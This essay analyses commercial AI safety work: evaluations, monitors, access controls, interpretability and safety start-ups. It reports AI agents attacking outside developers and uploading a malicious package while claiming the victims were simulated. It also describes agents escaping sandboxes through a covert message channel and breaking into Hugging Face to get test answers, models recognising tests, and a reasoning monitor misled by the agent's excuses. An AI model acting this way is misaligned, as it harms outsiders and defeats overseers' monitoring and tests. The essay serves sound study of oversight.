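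During the run, Mythos 5 had described the developer as a simulated "persona". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated for the institute whether this was an honest mistake. Long-running agents periodically replace the record of their work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real, and let the model continue in a simulation with no connection to the outside world. In separate copies, they asked it directly what it was doing.

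With about four additions, Mythos 5's output more often than not described an attack as harmful and outside its task, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 additions, it carried on with the attack in all 25 attempts. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25.

The model's reasons for thinking the developer was simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred that the developer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. All the bad reasons the researchers identified supported continuing the task. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured conclusions that let a model finish its task, but they didn't have the information about training to confirm it.

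For buyers of evaluation software, the most useful part of the investigation is the gap between the model's answers and its actions. A bank that tested an agent by asking what it would do in a difficult situation might get excellent answers but learn very little about how it would actually behave.

### Why the newer models did better

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, running each model between 200 and 500 times. Every scenario gave the model a legitimate hacking exercise, a history of failed attempts and a chance to attack somebody outside the exercise.

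| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
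| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Models can score zero for different reasons. GPT-5.5's usual reason for not attacking was that an attack would fail, so it might well have attacked if the job had been easier. Opus 5.5's usual reason was that an attack would be wrong, which is much more reassuring, provided that it would reason the same way outside a test.

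The institute and Anthropic disagree about why Anthropic's later models improved. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues could not rule out that the models had become better at recognising tests. The possibility of an alignment test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but far more often in those of the later Anthropic models.

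Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs. If the runs were independent and the model did not realise that they were tests, one could be 95% confident that its true rate in such situations was below about 1%. But suppose, purely for illustration, that it recognised 95% of the tests and always behaved well in those. Only 15 runs would then show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, and 15 clean runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 18%. Running the same tests another thousand times would be expensive and add little information.

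Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it may have attacked more readily because it thought nobody could get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to take such misconduct seriously, because models sometimes mistake real situations for simulated ones. Mythos 5 attacked a real person it had called simulated, and in 0.76% of traffic from real work inside OpenAI, the company found signs that a model thought it was in a simulation.

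### Whether earlier audits had given warning

Anthropic had already answered this question in September 2026 for four similar incidents in its own hacking tests, separate from the institute's. In one of them, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

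They had given some warning of this type of problem. Anthropic had previously reported milder cases of reckless behaviour and self-serving reasoning, such as a model that reasoned its way into price-fixing in a business simulation after describing the practice as unethical. But it had never tested models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave some signs of being real and others of being simulated. Some of the exercises in the institute's July test were similar, because configuration errors had put the route to the intended solution off limits.

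So the audits seem to have failed mainly because nobody had thought of the right scenario. There is less evidence that Mythos 5 passed them by recognising that they were tests, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in writing. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 afterwards what their simulation was for, 45% of its answers mentioned alignment.

Audits of other models would not have helped much either. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had checked whether four earlier models would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed case. But a model that would not sabotage research can still act recklessly when it gets stuck. Time is a further problem. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, an earlier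 model, a 24-hour alignment review before using it widely inside the company, and the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, during monitored use.

Commercial evaluation software could add many of the scenarios that tests now miss. Hobbhahn expects companies to automate test design enough that one could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027. A vendor with thousands of customers would also hear about strange situations that no researcher had imagined. But models could still recognise the scenarios as tests, and might do so more easily if a vendor reused them widely.

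Anthropic has since added an exercise with no permitted solution to its own tests. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30%. Both newer models had rates of 1% or less in the institute's scenarios. The teams used different scenarios and counted different actions, so the results don't contradict each other, but a single percentage is a poor guide to what a model would do on a customer's network. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the incidents had made the company less certain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic has also warned investors that alignment is hard to measure.

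### Monitors and access controls

Monitoring has an important advantage over testing because it is done while an agent does real work, so nobody has to invent a convincing scenario. The customer's interest in monitoring is also close to the public's. A company whose coding agent attacks a stranger's software project could be sued, so it has a reason to monitor the agent even if it isn't concerned about superintelligence.

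Monitoring will keep working only if the agent's actions or reasoning remain readable, the agent's excuses don't mislead the monitor, and something can stop the agent before it does damage. Anthropic checked several of its monitors against the three of its own incidents that it had studied in depth. The filters on Claude Fable 5, the general-use version of the model, would have blocked all three. The filters that block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, though known incidents are easier to catch.

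Another monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model had argued at length that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted the claim. Reading the reasoning had helped Baker and colleagues' monitor because their model often wrote that it was cheating. Mythos 5 instead wrote reasons to think its actions were harmless, and the monitor, by accepting them, did worse than a simple rule against uploading malicious packages would have.

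Monitoring will therefore probably transfer best to more capable systems where it depends on what an agent does, and vendors such as F5 are well placed to sell this kind of monitoring. It gets harder as agents become more capable, because a less capable monitor may miss the harm in an agent's action. A monitor that easily recognises an attack on a password page would have much more trouble detecting a subtle flaw in a thousand lines of otherwise excellent code.

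Access controls require the least understanding of the model. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. UK AISI drew a similar lesson from its July test, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It paused its riskiest hacking evaluations until it had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests.

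Hobbhahn is right that such controls work on almost any kind of AI. They also have an obvious commercial market, since companies have bought them for decades to keep out thieves. But they must be set up correctly, and the agent must be unable to get round them, which is harder to ensure as models get better at hacking. In July, Mythos 5 got past sign-up checks that GitHub had designed to keep out bots. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that growing ability partly explains why attempts became more common from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, because obstacles that had deterred the earlier models did not deter the later ones.

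Safety also conflicts with what customers want from agents. The safest agent has no internet access, no email account and no permission to change files, but hardly anyone would pay for it. Each customer will choose a level of access that suits its own risks, and a retailer may allow quite a lot.

### Looking inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability might still work on models that detect when they are being tested and behave better as a result. If researchers could read a model's aims from its internal computations, they would depend less on its behaviour during tests.

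As a language model processes each word, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Individual numbers rarely mean anything by themselves. A popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second, smaller network that rewrites each list *x* as a sum of reusable parts:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of numbers called a feature, each *f* is that feature's current strength, and *b* is a constant. There may be tens of thousands of features, but training pushes the autoencoder to use only a few at a time. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to something a person can name, such as legal language or a programming error.

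In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such tools could help uncover a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to do whatever it thought the scoring system used in training would reward, whether or not users wanted it, and then to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internal workings and training data. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing behaviour, so the result is better evidence that access helps than that any one tool does.

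It was also a single model with a single secret. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained versions of Llama 3.3, an openly available model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or showing a bias towards Russia's interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from sample conversations and others from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which made 56 models in all.

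An AI agent investigating the model could chat with it and use one additional tool, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts with chat alone, and in 58% with the best tool. That tool used another AI model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. The tool did not examine the suspect model's internals.

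The tools that did look inside the models were less useful, and sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model, though they had some successes. One model had a hidden bias against AI regulation, which the agent found in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in 15 with the best tool. With a sparse autoencoder, which drew its attention to features about regulation, it found the bias in eight.

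Often the tool revealed useful information but the agent failed to use it. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing answers that worked only for the tests. The sparse autoencoder highlighted features related to programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is now out of date, and a better model might have made use of those features. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap between what a tool reveals and what an agent does with it may narrow.

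Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025 after disappointing results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests, including kinds missing from the training data. A much simpler method, which checks whether a weighted sum of the model's activations exceeds a threshold, did better. This counts against one popular tool but not the whole field, since the simpler method also uses the model's activations.

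When Anthropic investigated Mythos 5's attack on PyPI, it used interpretability to examine whether the model believed its own claim to be in a simulation, the kind of problem the field hopes to solve. The evidence "weakly suggested" that in some cases the model's statements did not match its internal state. This result falls short of a reliable warning before release, even though Anthropic was studying a known incident in its own model.

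For these tools to work on more capable systems, investigators will need access to the models' internals, and future models will have to store information there in a form that people or other models can decode. Hobbhahn thinks many methods would carry over at least partly to new model designs. Developers will also need to avoid training models to look harmless to the tools. Baker and colleagues found that such training made models' written reasoning less informative, and it could do the same to activations.

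### Who pays for interpretability

Goodfire's business depends on selling interpretability tools, so it is a good example for studying whether paying customers lead interpretability research towards or away from the hardest cases.

Tools made for today's customers may not work on more capable systems, because most customers have easy cases. A company that wants to know why its model misreads invoices has a model that is not hiding anything. In AuditBench, tools that examined the models' internals raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had only the milder training against confession. On the models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points, apparently because they distracted the agent. A vendor that relied on feedback from customers with easy cases could improve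 its product steadily for years without noticing that it was getting no better at the hard ones.

Frontier labs are the customers most likely to have hard cases. Goodfire's work as an outside assessor for OpenAI should give it access to very capable models and a reason to look for concealed problems. But there are few such labs, and each can decide how much an outsider sees. Goodfire reportedly refused to be bought by OpenAI, which could equally mean that it wants to serve every lab or that it expects a higher price.

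Commercial work can also benefit research that no customer has requested. The sparse autoencoders in AuditBench came from Goodfire, which had released them publicly in January 2025. This allowed Sheshadri and colleagues to test the autoencoders and find that they helped little. A company that cared only about sales would have had little reason to make such a test possible.

Ordinary customers probably lead interpretability developers to work on problems in models that are not hiding anything, while the labs lead them to work on harder problems. Hobbhahn's criterion is that improving a product for its customers should also improve safety at the frontier. Agent monitoring often meets it, because a bank's agent and a lab's agent can go wrong in the same way. Interpretability meets it only if somebody checks the tools on models that conceal things. On the 14 AuditBench models that were hardest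 to audit, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. The models are public, so any buyer could ask a vendor for its results on those 14, but a company trying to find out why an invoice was misread has no particular reason to ask.

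## Whether safety work that sells would happen anyway, and whether it can do harm

Even a tool that works on far more capable systems makes little difference if somebody else was about to build it. The additionality of work is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a donor pays for a filter that blocks requests for help with making a dangerous virus, and a frontier lab starts using it on 1 January. If the lab would otherwise have finished its own filter on 1 April, the donor has bought three months of protection, however many years the lab uses the filter.

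Three months could matter a lot if the lab releases a dangerous model in February. But the gift may also do harm. Suppose users make 1,000 dangerous requests a month. The donor's filter stops 800 of them, and the lab's own would have stopped 950. By April, the donor has stopped 2,400 requests that would otherwise have got through. If the lab is satisfied with the gift and cancels its own filter, an extra 150 requests get through every month from then on, which cancels out the benefit after 16 months.

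The donor should also consider what the lab's engineers did with the time they saved, and what else the money could have paid for. Both are hard to know, but a lab's existing research gives some idea of what it would do unaided.

### What the labs were already studying

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by approach. Because companies keep some research secret, the paper also describes how each approach might affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products.

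| Approach | Papers | Commercial reasons for or against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | 31 (39%) | Quickly makes models much more helpful |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 (24%) | May help engineers improve models; attracts skilled staff |
| Robustness | 10 (13%) | Lets companies sell AI for higher-stakes work |
| Safety evaluations | 9 (11%) | Help satisfy regulators and support claims of safety |
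| Safety by design (new kinds of AI that are safer from the start, ideally with mathematical proof) | 2 (3%) | Would pay off late, if at all |
| Model organisms (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, so as to study them) | 1 (1%) | Little use in products; might alarm the public or lead to regulation |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | Useful for selling agents, but blame for failures is hard to assign |
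| Control (keeping a model harmless even if it has a wrong aim) | 0 | Little publicity value; might let companies use models they don't trust |

The other eight papers dealt with honesty, power-seeking and unlearning.

Delaney and colleagues expected three approaches to stay neglected: safety by design, model organisms and multi-agent safety. A donor who funded one of these would be less likely to duplicate a company's work. But an approach may be neglected because it is unpromising, and the researchers did not try to judge which ones would succeed.

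The count is limited because it gives each paper a single category and leaves out anything the companies did not publish. The missing work probably matters most for robustness, because describing a defence can help attackers. Delaney and colleagues deliberately ignored the values of the people who run the labs. They suggest that the many interpretability papers may owe more to Anthropic, which wrote most of them, than to any general commercial incentive.

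Delaney and colleagues' forecast is now two years old, and parts of it are out of date. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a model organism, a model with a hidden objective, although the forecast had allowed for Anthropic continuing such work against its commercial interests. OpenAI has also taken up multi-agent safety. In August 2026 it said it was training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, after a serious accident in which its agents had followed such instructions. Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to neglect multi-agent safety because nobody would know whom to blame when several companies' systems interacted badly. All the agents in this accident belonged to OpenAI, so it was clear which company was responsible. The forecast may still hold for accidents between different companies' agents.

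### The research that companies don't publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found little sign that companies study the problems of products already on sale more than other problems. They examined 9,439 papers on generative AI, published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178 as research on safety or reliability.

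The companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only about 4% of their papers dealt with risks such as misinformation, persuasion, errors in medical or financial settings, and copyright, compared with 6% of university papers. After adjusting for shared authorship, Strauss and colleagues counted eight company papers on misinformation and 53 from universities. Only four papers in the database dealt with moderation and filtering, although filters are among the products that AI security vendors sell most eagerly.

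The percentages are rough because they come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts. The medical search, for example, used terms for hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so it would miss a paper that mentioned only patients and diagnoses. But a better list of keywords would probably not close such a large gap.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the missing papers to commercial incentives and to the labs' preoccupation with existential risk, which directs attention to the model itself and away from how people use it. A company can see every conversation customers have with its product, and it has good reason to fix what annoys them. It has much less reason to publish a study of the harm, which a competitor could learn from and a claimant's lawyer could quote in court. So companies may be doing this work without publishing it. The lack of papers suggests that outsiders could add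 something by making the evidence public, but the companies hold most of the data. Strauss and colleagues would therefore require companies to give approved researchers access to records from deployed systems, in exchange for some legal protection.

Delaney and colleagues worried that labs would neglect research whose benefits were distant and speculative, while Strauss and colleagues think labs already pay too much attention to speculative dangers. Both can be right, because a great deal of safety work lies between addressing a chatbot's medical errors and building a new kind of AI that is mathematically proven safe, and much of that work makes models easier to sell.

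### When outside work replaces a company's own

In the filter example, the donor at least gained three months. On a more pessimistic view, outside work may gain nothing, because commercial demand sets how much safety a company wants. If somebody else supplies part of it, the company supplies less.

The earlier example of a company worth $400 billion shows how this would work. The company chose its safety spending *s*, in billions of dollars, to minimise *s* + 4/(1 + *s*), and so spent $1 billion. Now suppose that donors pay for *d* billion dollars' worth of the same kind of work. The company minimises

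*s* + 4/(1 + *s* + *d*)

and the answer is *s* = 1 − *d*. If donors give $0.3 billion, the company cuts its own spending to $0.7 billion. Total spending remains $1 billion and the probability of a catastrophe does not change. The donors have simply saved the company $0.3 billion, which it can spend on making its models more capable. Only when they give more than the company would have spent in the first place do they make anybody safer.

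By contrast, the company worth $100 billion spent nothing on safety, so it has nothing to cut. The donors' $0.3 billion adds to the total in full and lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.77%. A free, public safety tool may therefore do little at the labs that invest most in safety and much more at those that invest least, provided the latter install it.

The argument also assumes that outside work is a perfect substitute for the company's own, which is often false. A lab cannot supply its own independent evaluation, however much it spends. It also would not cut its monitoring budget because a donor funded research on how countries could verify an AI treaty. People who make the argument accept this, and advise donors to fund policy work or ambitious research that no company would pay for.

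Some outside work even makes companies spend more. If the larger company learned from researchers that a catastrophe was four times as likely as it had believed, it would minimise *s* + 16/(1 + *s*) and triple its spending to $3 billion. So discovering a danger and supplying a remedy can have opposite effects on a company's budget, even if the same researchers do both.

### The Hugging Face incident

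An accident can change a company's estimate of the danger much faster than a research paper can. In July 2026, OpenAI reduced its models' safeguards to test how well they could hack, and ran them as separate agents on isolated virtual computers. The agents found a way to leave one another messages in an internal software service, then exploited unknown flaws to reach the internet. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test.

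Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI system, without naming an owner. The intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. According to Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, METR investigated independently and counted 1,206 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Over 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

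Experts disagree about how to describe this. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), thinks the agent had not "gone rogue", because it did what OpenAI had asked, though it cheated to do it. His description of the motive is fair but not very reassuring, since hundreds of agents broke into someone else's servers to improve a test result.

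OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". In response, the company had paused part of the training of its latest models, moved staff to security and alignment, and committed much more computing power to monitoring agents' written reasoning. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI said that the work had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", and that its next model's abilities were a separate reason for some of the new safeguards.

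This supports the claim that a visible accident can raise a company's spending on safety, but it is weaker evidence that customers caused the increase. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or how its products worked, so customers had little direct reason to complain. Fear of regulation, damage to its reputation and alarm among its staff could all have produced the same response. Security companies have since paid large sums for Fiddler and Zenity, which is consistent with rising demand for agent monitoring, but such purchases were already growing before July.

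When OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, attempts to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it is easier to catch an attack one already knows about. OpenAI already had both safeguards, which it had built for its customers, but used neither in the original tests, which involved no customers. A donor who had paid for a better monitor would have achieved nothing there, but a rule requiring labs to monitor internal tests might have prevented the break-in.

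### Could preventing accidents delay regulation?

A second argument against safety work that sells is that it may delay the laws that would have prevented a catastrophe. Companies pay for tools that prevent small, embarrassing failures. The argument assumes that such failures make companies and governments take AI more seriously, and that governments act mainly after they happen.

Supporters of the argument limit it to the period before AI systems could overpower people. During that period, an accident is frightening but survivable, and people can learn from it. Later, people might not recover from the first serious failure, so tools that contain a misbehaving model become essential. The argument also does not apply to research that has no effect on how often accidents happen or whether people notice them.

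An example with invented numbers shows how a safety tool could increase the risk of catastrophe. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a visible accident this year, and that an accident would lead to laws that halve the later risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The overall risk of catastrophe is then 1.8%. A monitoring tool that halves the chance of an accident raises this to 1.9%, because the laws become less likely. But if the tool also directly reduces the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, the overall risk falls to 1.71%, which is lower than the 1.8% without the tool, so the tool is worth having. The argument against safety products therefore applies more strongly to those that only prevent embarrassment than to those that would also help in a real emergency.

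It also needs governments to respond to accidents, and American politicians responded to this one. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. It would require developers of the most advanced models to be able to slow or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to do so, according to an article from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). A second article from Lieu's office describes a bill from six other members that would make developers submit their most powerful models to independent security audits. On 31 July, members of Congress wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to ask for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

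In September two more members introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency write standards for securing agents. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) nonetheless described Washington as slow to respond. Introducing bills and sending letters is easier than passing laws, and some of this activity would have happened anyway. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) notes that Moran had already introduced a bill in late June to make developers report safety incidents.

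Earlier incidents had even less effect. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a blog post from August 2026, lists several that politicians largely ignored. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its programming tool to automate most of the work in several attacks. Between December and February, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. The second case did far more measurable damage than the break-in at Hugging Face, yet it drew almost no response.

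The post suggests that the Hugging Face incident got attention partly because the labs said it was important. If so, the number of accidents matters less than whether someone with authority investigates and explains them. People who want governments to take warnings seriously can then work on incident reporting and investigation without leaving anyone unprotected.

Safety tools can also reveal accidents that would have gone unnoticed. Hugging Face detected the intrusion largely with its own AI tools. Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement and found similar incidents that it had missed. With fewer monitoring products, there might have been more accidents and fewer warnings. But a warning may not reach the people who need it. A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board in late May, but the people who handled the July security problem did not know about it.

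There is also a moral objection to withholding protection so that accidents will persuade politicians, because it would use the outsiders who are harmed as a means to that end. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in OpenAI's test. Nobody knows when accidents will stop being survivable, so someone who holds back a useful tool until then could easily wait too long.

### Safety work that makes AI more capable

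Training on human feedback, the largest category in Delaney and colleagues' count, began as a safety technique and became one of the main reasons that chatbots are pleasant to use. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts their choices:

P(a person prefers answer A to answer B) = 1/(1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to win. An answer that scores one point more wins about 73% of the time. Further training adjusts the main model to produce high-scoring answers.

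The formula does not separate safety from usefulness. People tend to prefer answers that avoid insults and address the question, so the same training improves both safety and usefulness. Work like this is called dual use because it is done for safety but also makes AI more capable or easier to sell. Strauss and colleagues say that such research helped bring Anthropic's and OpenAI's products to prominence. If wider use attracts investment that leads to dangerous models sooner, a successful safety technique may have increased the risk it was meant to reduce.

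Safety evaluations can have a similar effect. To find out whether a model could do something dangerous, testers often have to help it perform as well as possible, for instance by building software that lets it browse the internet. Delaney and colleagues note that developers can use what they learn from this to build better agents.

Some AI safety researchers make the same complaint about interpretability by comparing it with the American moon programme. The government had a second reason to pay for moon rockets because they had much in common with rockets that could carry warheads. By this analogy, labs support interpretability because understanding a model can help engineers make it more powerful, while interpretability researchers prefer to think about the nobler purpose.

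A good reply is that interpretability has so far been a poor way to improve products. Its benefits are indirect and hard to trace to any particular discovery, so a company that cared only about returns would usually neglect it. The labs may have supported it because their leaders were thinking many years ahead, or because it helped them recruit and look responsible. Either could be true without a secret plan to make models more capable. Delaney and colleagues thought the commercial benefit was uncertain but potentially large, so the analogy could become more accurate as the tools improve.

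If safety work would have happened anyway, the researchers who did it deserve less blame for its harms as well as less credit for its benefits. If OpenAI would have developed training from human feedback within months for purely commercial reasons, the safety researchers who worked on it brought the benefits and harms forward by only those months. It would be inconsistent to dismiss a technique's safety gains as inevitable but hold its inventors responsible for all the effects of its commercial success.

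### Tests that reassure too much

A safety product can also do harm by making people take more risks. Suppose that ten of every 100 models are dangerous and a test catches two of them. If a company withholds those two and changes nothing else, the test prevents a fifth of the harm. But suppose the company also gives the models that pass more access, which doubles the damage a dangerous one could do. The eight that the test missed can then do as much harm as 16 could before, which is more than all ten could have done without the test.

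Labs have some reason to prefer tests like this. Delaney and colleagues warn that a company that designs its own evaluations may make them look rigorous while keeping them fairly easy to pass. Hiring an outside tester only partly solves the problem, because testers who want more work may learn that being lenient gets them hired. Delaney and colleagues therefore want governments and philanthropists to support evaluation research even though companies already do plenty of it. Researchers funded this way can add to what companies do, because they are free to write tests that labs would rather not take.

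Critics of commercial safety work fear the same effect on a larger scale, with each new technique giving labs an excuse to move faster while the risk stays at its previous level. How much this matters depends on what holds the labs back. Money and competition between countries seem to drive the race much more than confidence in alignment does, so taking away the techniques might not slow it much. But OpenAI paused some of its training when it lost confidence in its safeguards, which suggests that confidence affects the pace at least sometimes.

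### The case for safety start-ups

Geoff Ralston, the investor who hopes AI safety will follow the path of cybersecurity, argues that safety "will not scale through philanthropy or regulation alone". He runs the Safe AI Fund and was president of the start-up programme Y Combinator from 2019 to 2022. Other supporters of safety start-ups include people who run them or train their founders, so most of those arguing for these companies stand to gain from them.

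Their best argument is that start-ups can bring more money into safety work. Only a few large donors fund AI safety, and an organisation that depends on them may have to close when one loses interest. A start-up with a promising product can approach many investors and attract engineers by offering them shares. If it succeeds, its founders and early employees will have money to put into further safety work. This is close to the flywheel that Faculty described in 2019, except that the money first goes to individuals, who may spend it on something else.

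Supporters also value the feedback that companies get from customers. A research group can spend years on a problem that matters only to its funders, whereas a company whose product is useless soon finds out. Hobbhahn argued that companies also see more real failures than academics do. They can put a fix into thousands of systems without persuading each customer to read a paper. That is a real advantage, but sales measure what customers value, which may be unrelated to catastrophic risk.

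Demand for a safety tool does not guarantee that anyone will build it soon, because markets often leave profitable things undone. People had been paying online since the 1990s, but Stripe, which made it easy for programmers to accept payments, did not start until 2010. A founder who brings a safety tool forward by a few months may do a lot of good if dangerous systems are close. This reply to the worry about additionality is much more persuasive for a product that nobody sells yet than for another agent monitor.

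Ralston's investments vary in their relevance to catastrophic risk. Lucid Computing verifies where an AI system is running. Companies might buy this to comply with data rules, and governments could perhaps use something similar to check that a rival is keeping an agreement. Chimera Cybersecurity protects small businesses from cyberattacks, which is useful but has little to do with an AI system that pursues a wrong aim. The fund has also backed the insurer that employs Trout. Ralston acknowledges that investors in such companies are "chasing returns" and that wider benefits are a side effect.

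The third harm critics fear, after dual use and false assurance, is that pressure to produce those returns will pull a company away from its original purpose. A founder who set out to detect deception in frontier models may find that customers want a cheaper way to catch rude chatbots. If the company has only a year's money left, building the chatbot product is sensible, but after several such decisions nothing may remain of the original purpose. Critics say this has happened so often that donors and employees should distrust any safety start-up until it proves itself. They often cite Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI to build a company focused on safety and which is now a frontier lab itself. Defenders answer that one example does not establish a pattern, and that Anthropic's position gives it influence over how others use AI.

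Customers sometimes pull a company towards work on catastrophic risk. Fiddler's move into agent monitoring, for example, brought it considerably closer to the problem. Non-profits also face temptations, such as choosing research to please grant-makers or conference reviewers. But donors can fund work that has no customers, which investors who expect a return generally can't do.

American founders can partly protect themselves by registering as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. This gives directors legal protection if they turn down profitable work that would distract from that purpose. But the company would still need another way to pay its staff if customers wanted to buy only that work.

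Ralston argues that profit is unlikely to solve problems such as existential threats, permanent authoritarian rule through mass surveillance, and a society that can no longer agree on what is real. For these, Ralston calls for public investment, international cooperation and sustained research into alignment and governance. A donor who funds such work is less likely to be paying for something a company would have done anyway.

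## What companies tell customers and investors about safety

Customers and investors who would pay for safety still have to recognise it. If they can't, careful companies may be at a disadvantage, because they have higher costs and get nothing in return.

Suppose half the vendors in a market sell a safe product that costs $90 to make, and the other half sell an unsafe one that costs $50. Buyers would pay $100 for a product they knew was safe and $60 for one they knew was unsafe. Every vendor claims its product is safe, so buyers can't tell the products apart and will pay only the average, $80. Vendors of the safe product lose $10 on each sale and leave the market. Buyers are left with unsafe products, although they would have paid enough to cover the cost of safe ones.

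A safety claim can prevent this if buyers can check it, or if making it would cost a careless company too much. A warranty works in the second way. Suppose a vendor promises to pay $300 if its product fails, and safe products fail 1% of the time while unsafe ones fail 20%. The promise costs a careful vendor an average of $3 per sale and a careless one $60. If passing for safe would let the careless vendor charge only $40 more, it won't make the promise, and buyers can trust a vendor that does. But a warranty works only if the vendor could afford to pay out, so no company can offer a meaningful one against a catastrophe.

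A lab can instead promise to stop work if its models become too dangerous. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, examines Anthropic's version of this promise, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to one longtime critic, employees said more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". But the original text only implied that Anthropic would pause, and it allowed the company to revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced some of the policy's numerical limits with more qualitative ones. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, then cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

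A promise that a company can withdraw once keeping it hurts its business is weak evidence of what the company will do then. The escape clause may still be sensible, since a lab that stopped alone might let a less careful one take the lead.

### What sellers mean by "safe"

Applied AI firms mostly use "safety" to mean reliability and compliance. Faculty's page for clients is typical, and the announcements of the company's sale used "safe" to describe the orderly adoption of AI.

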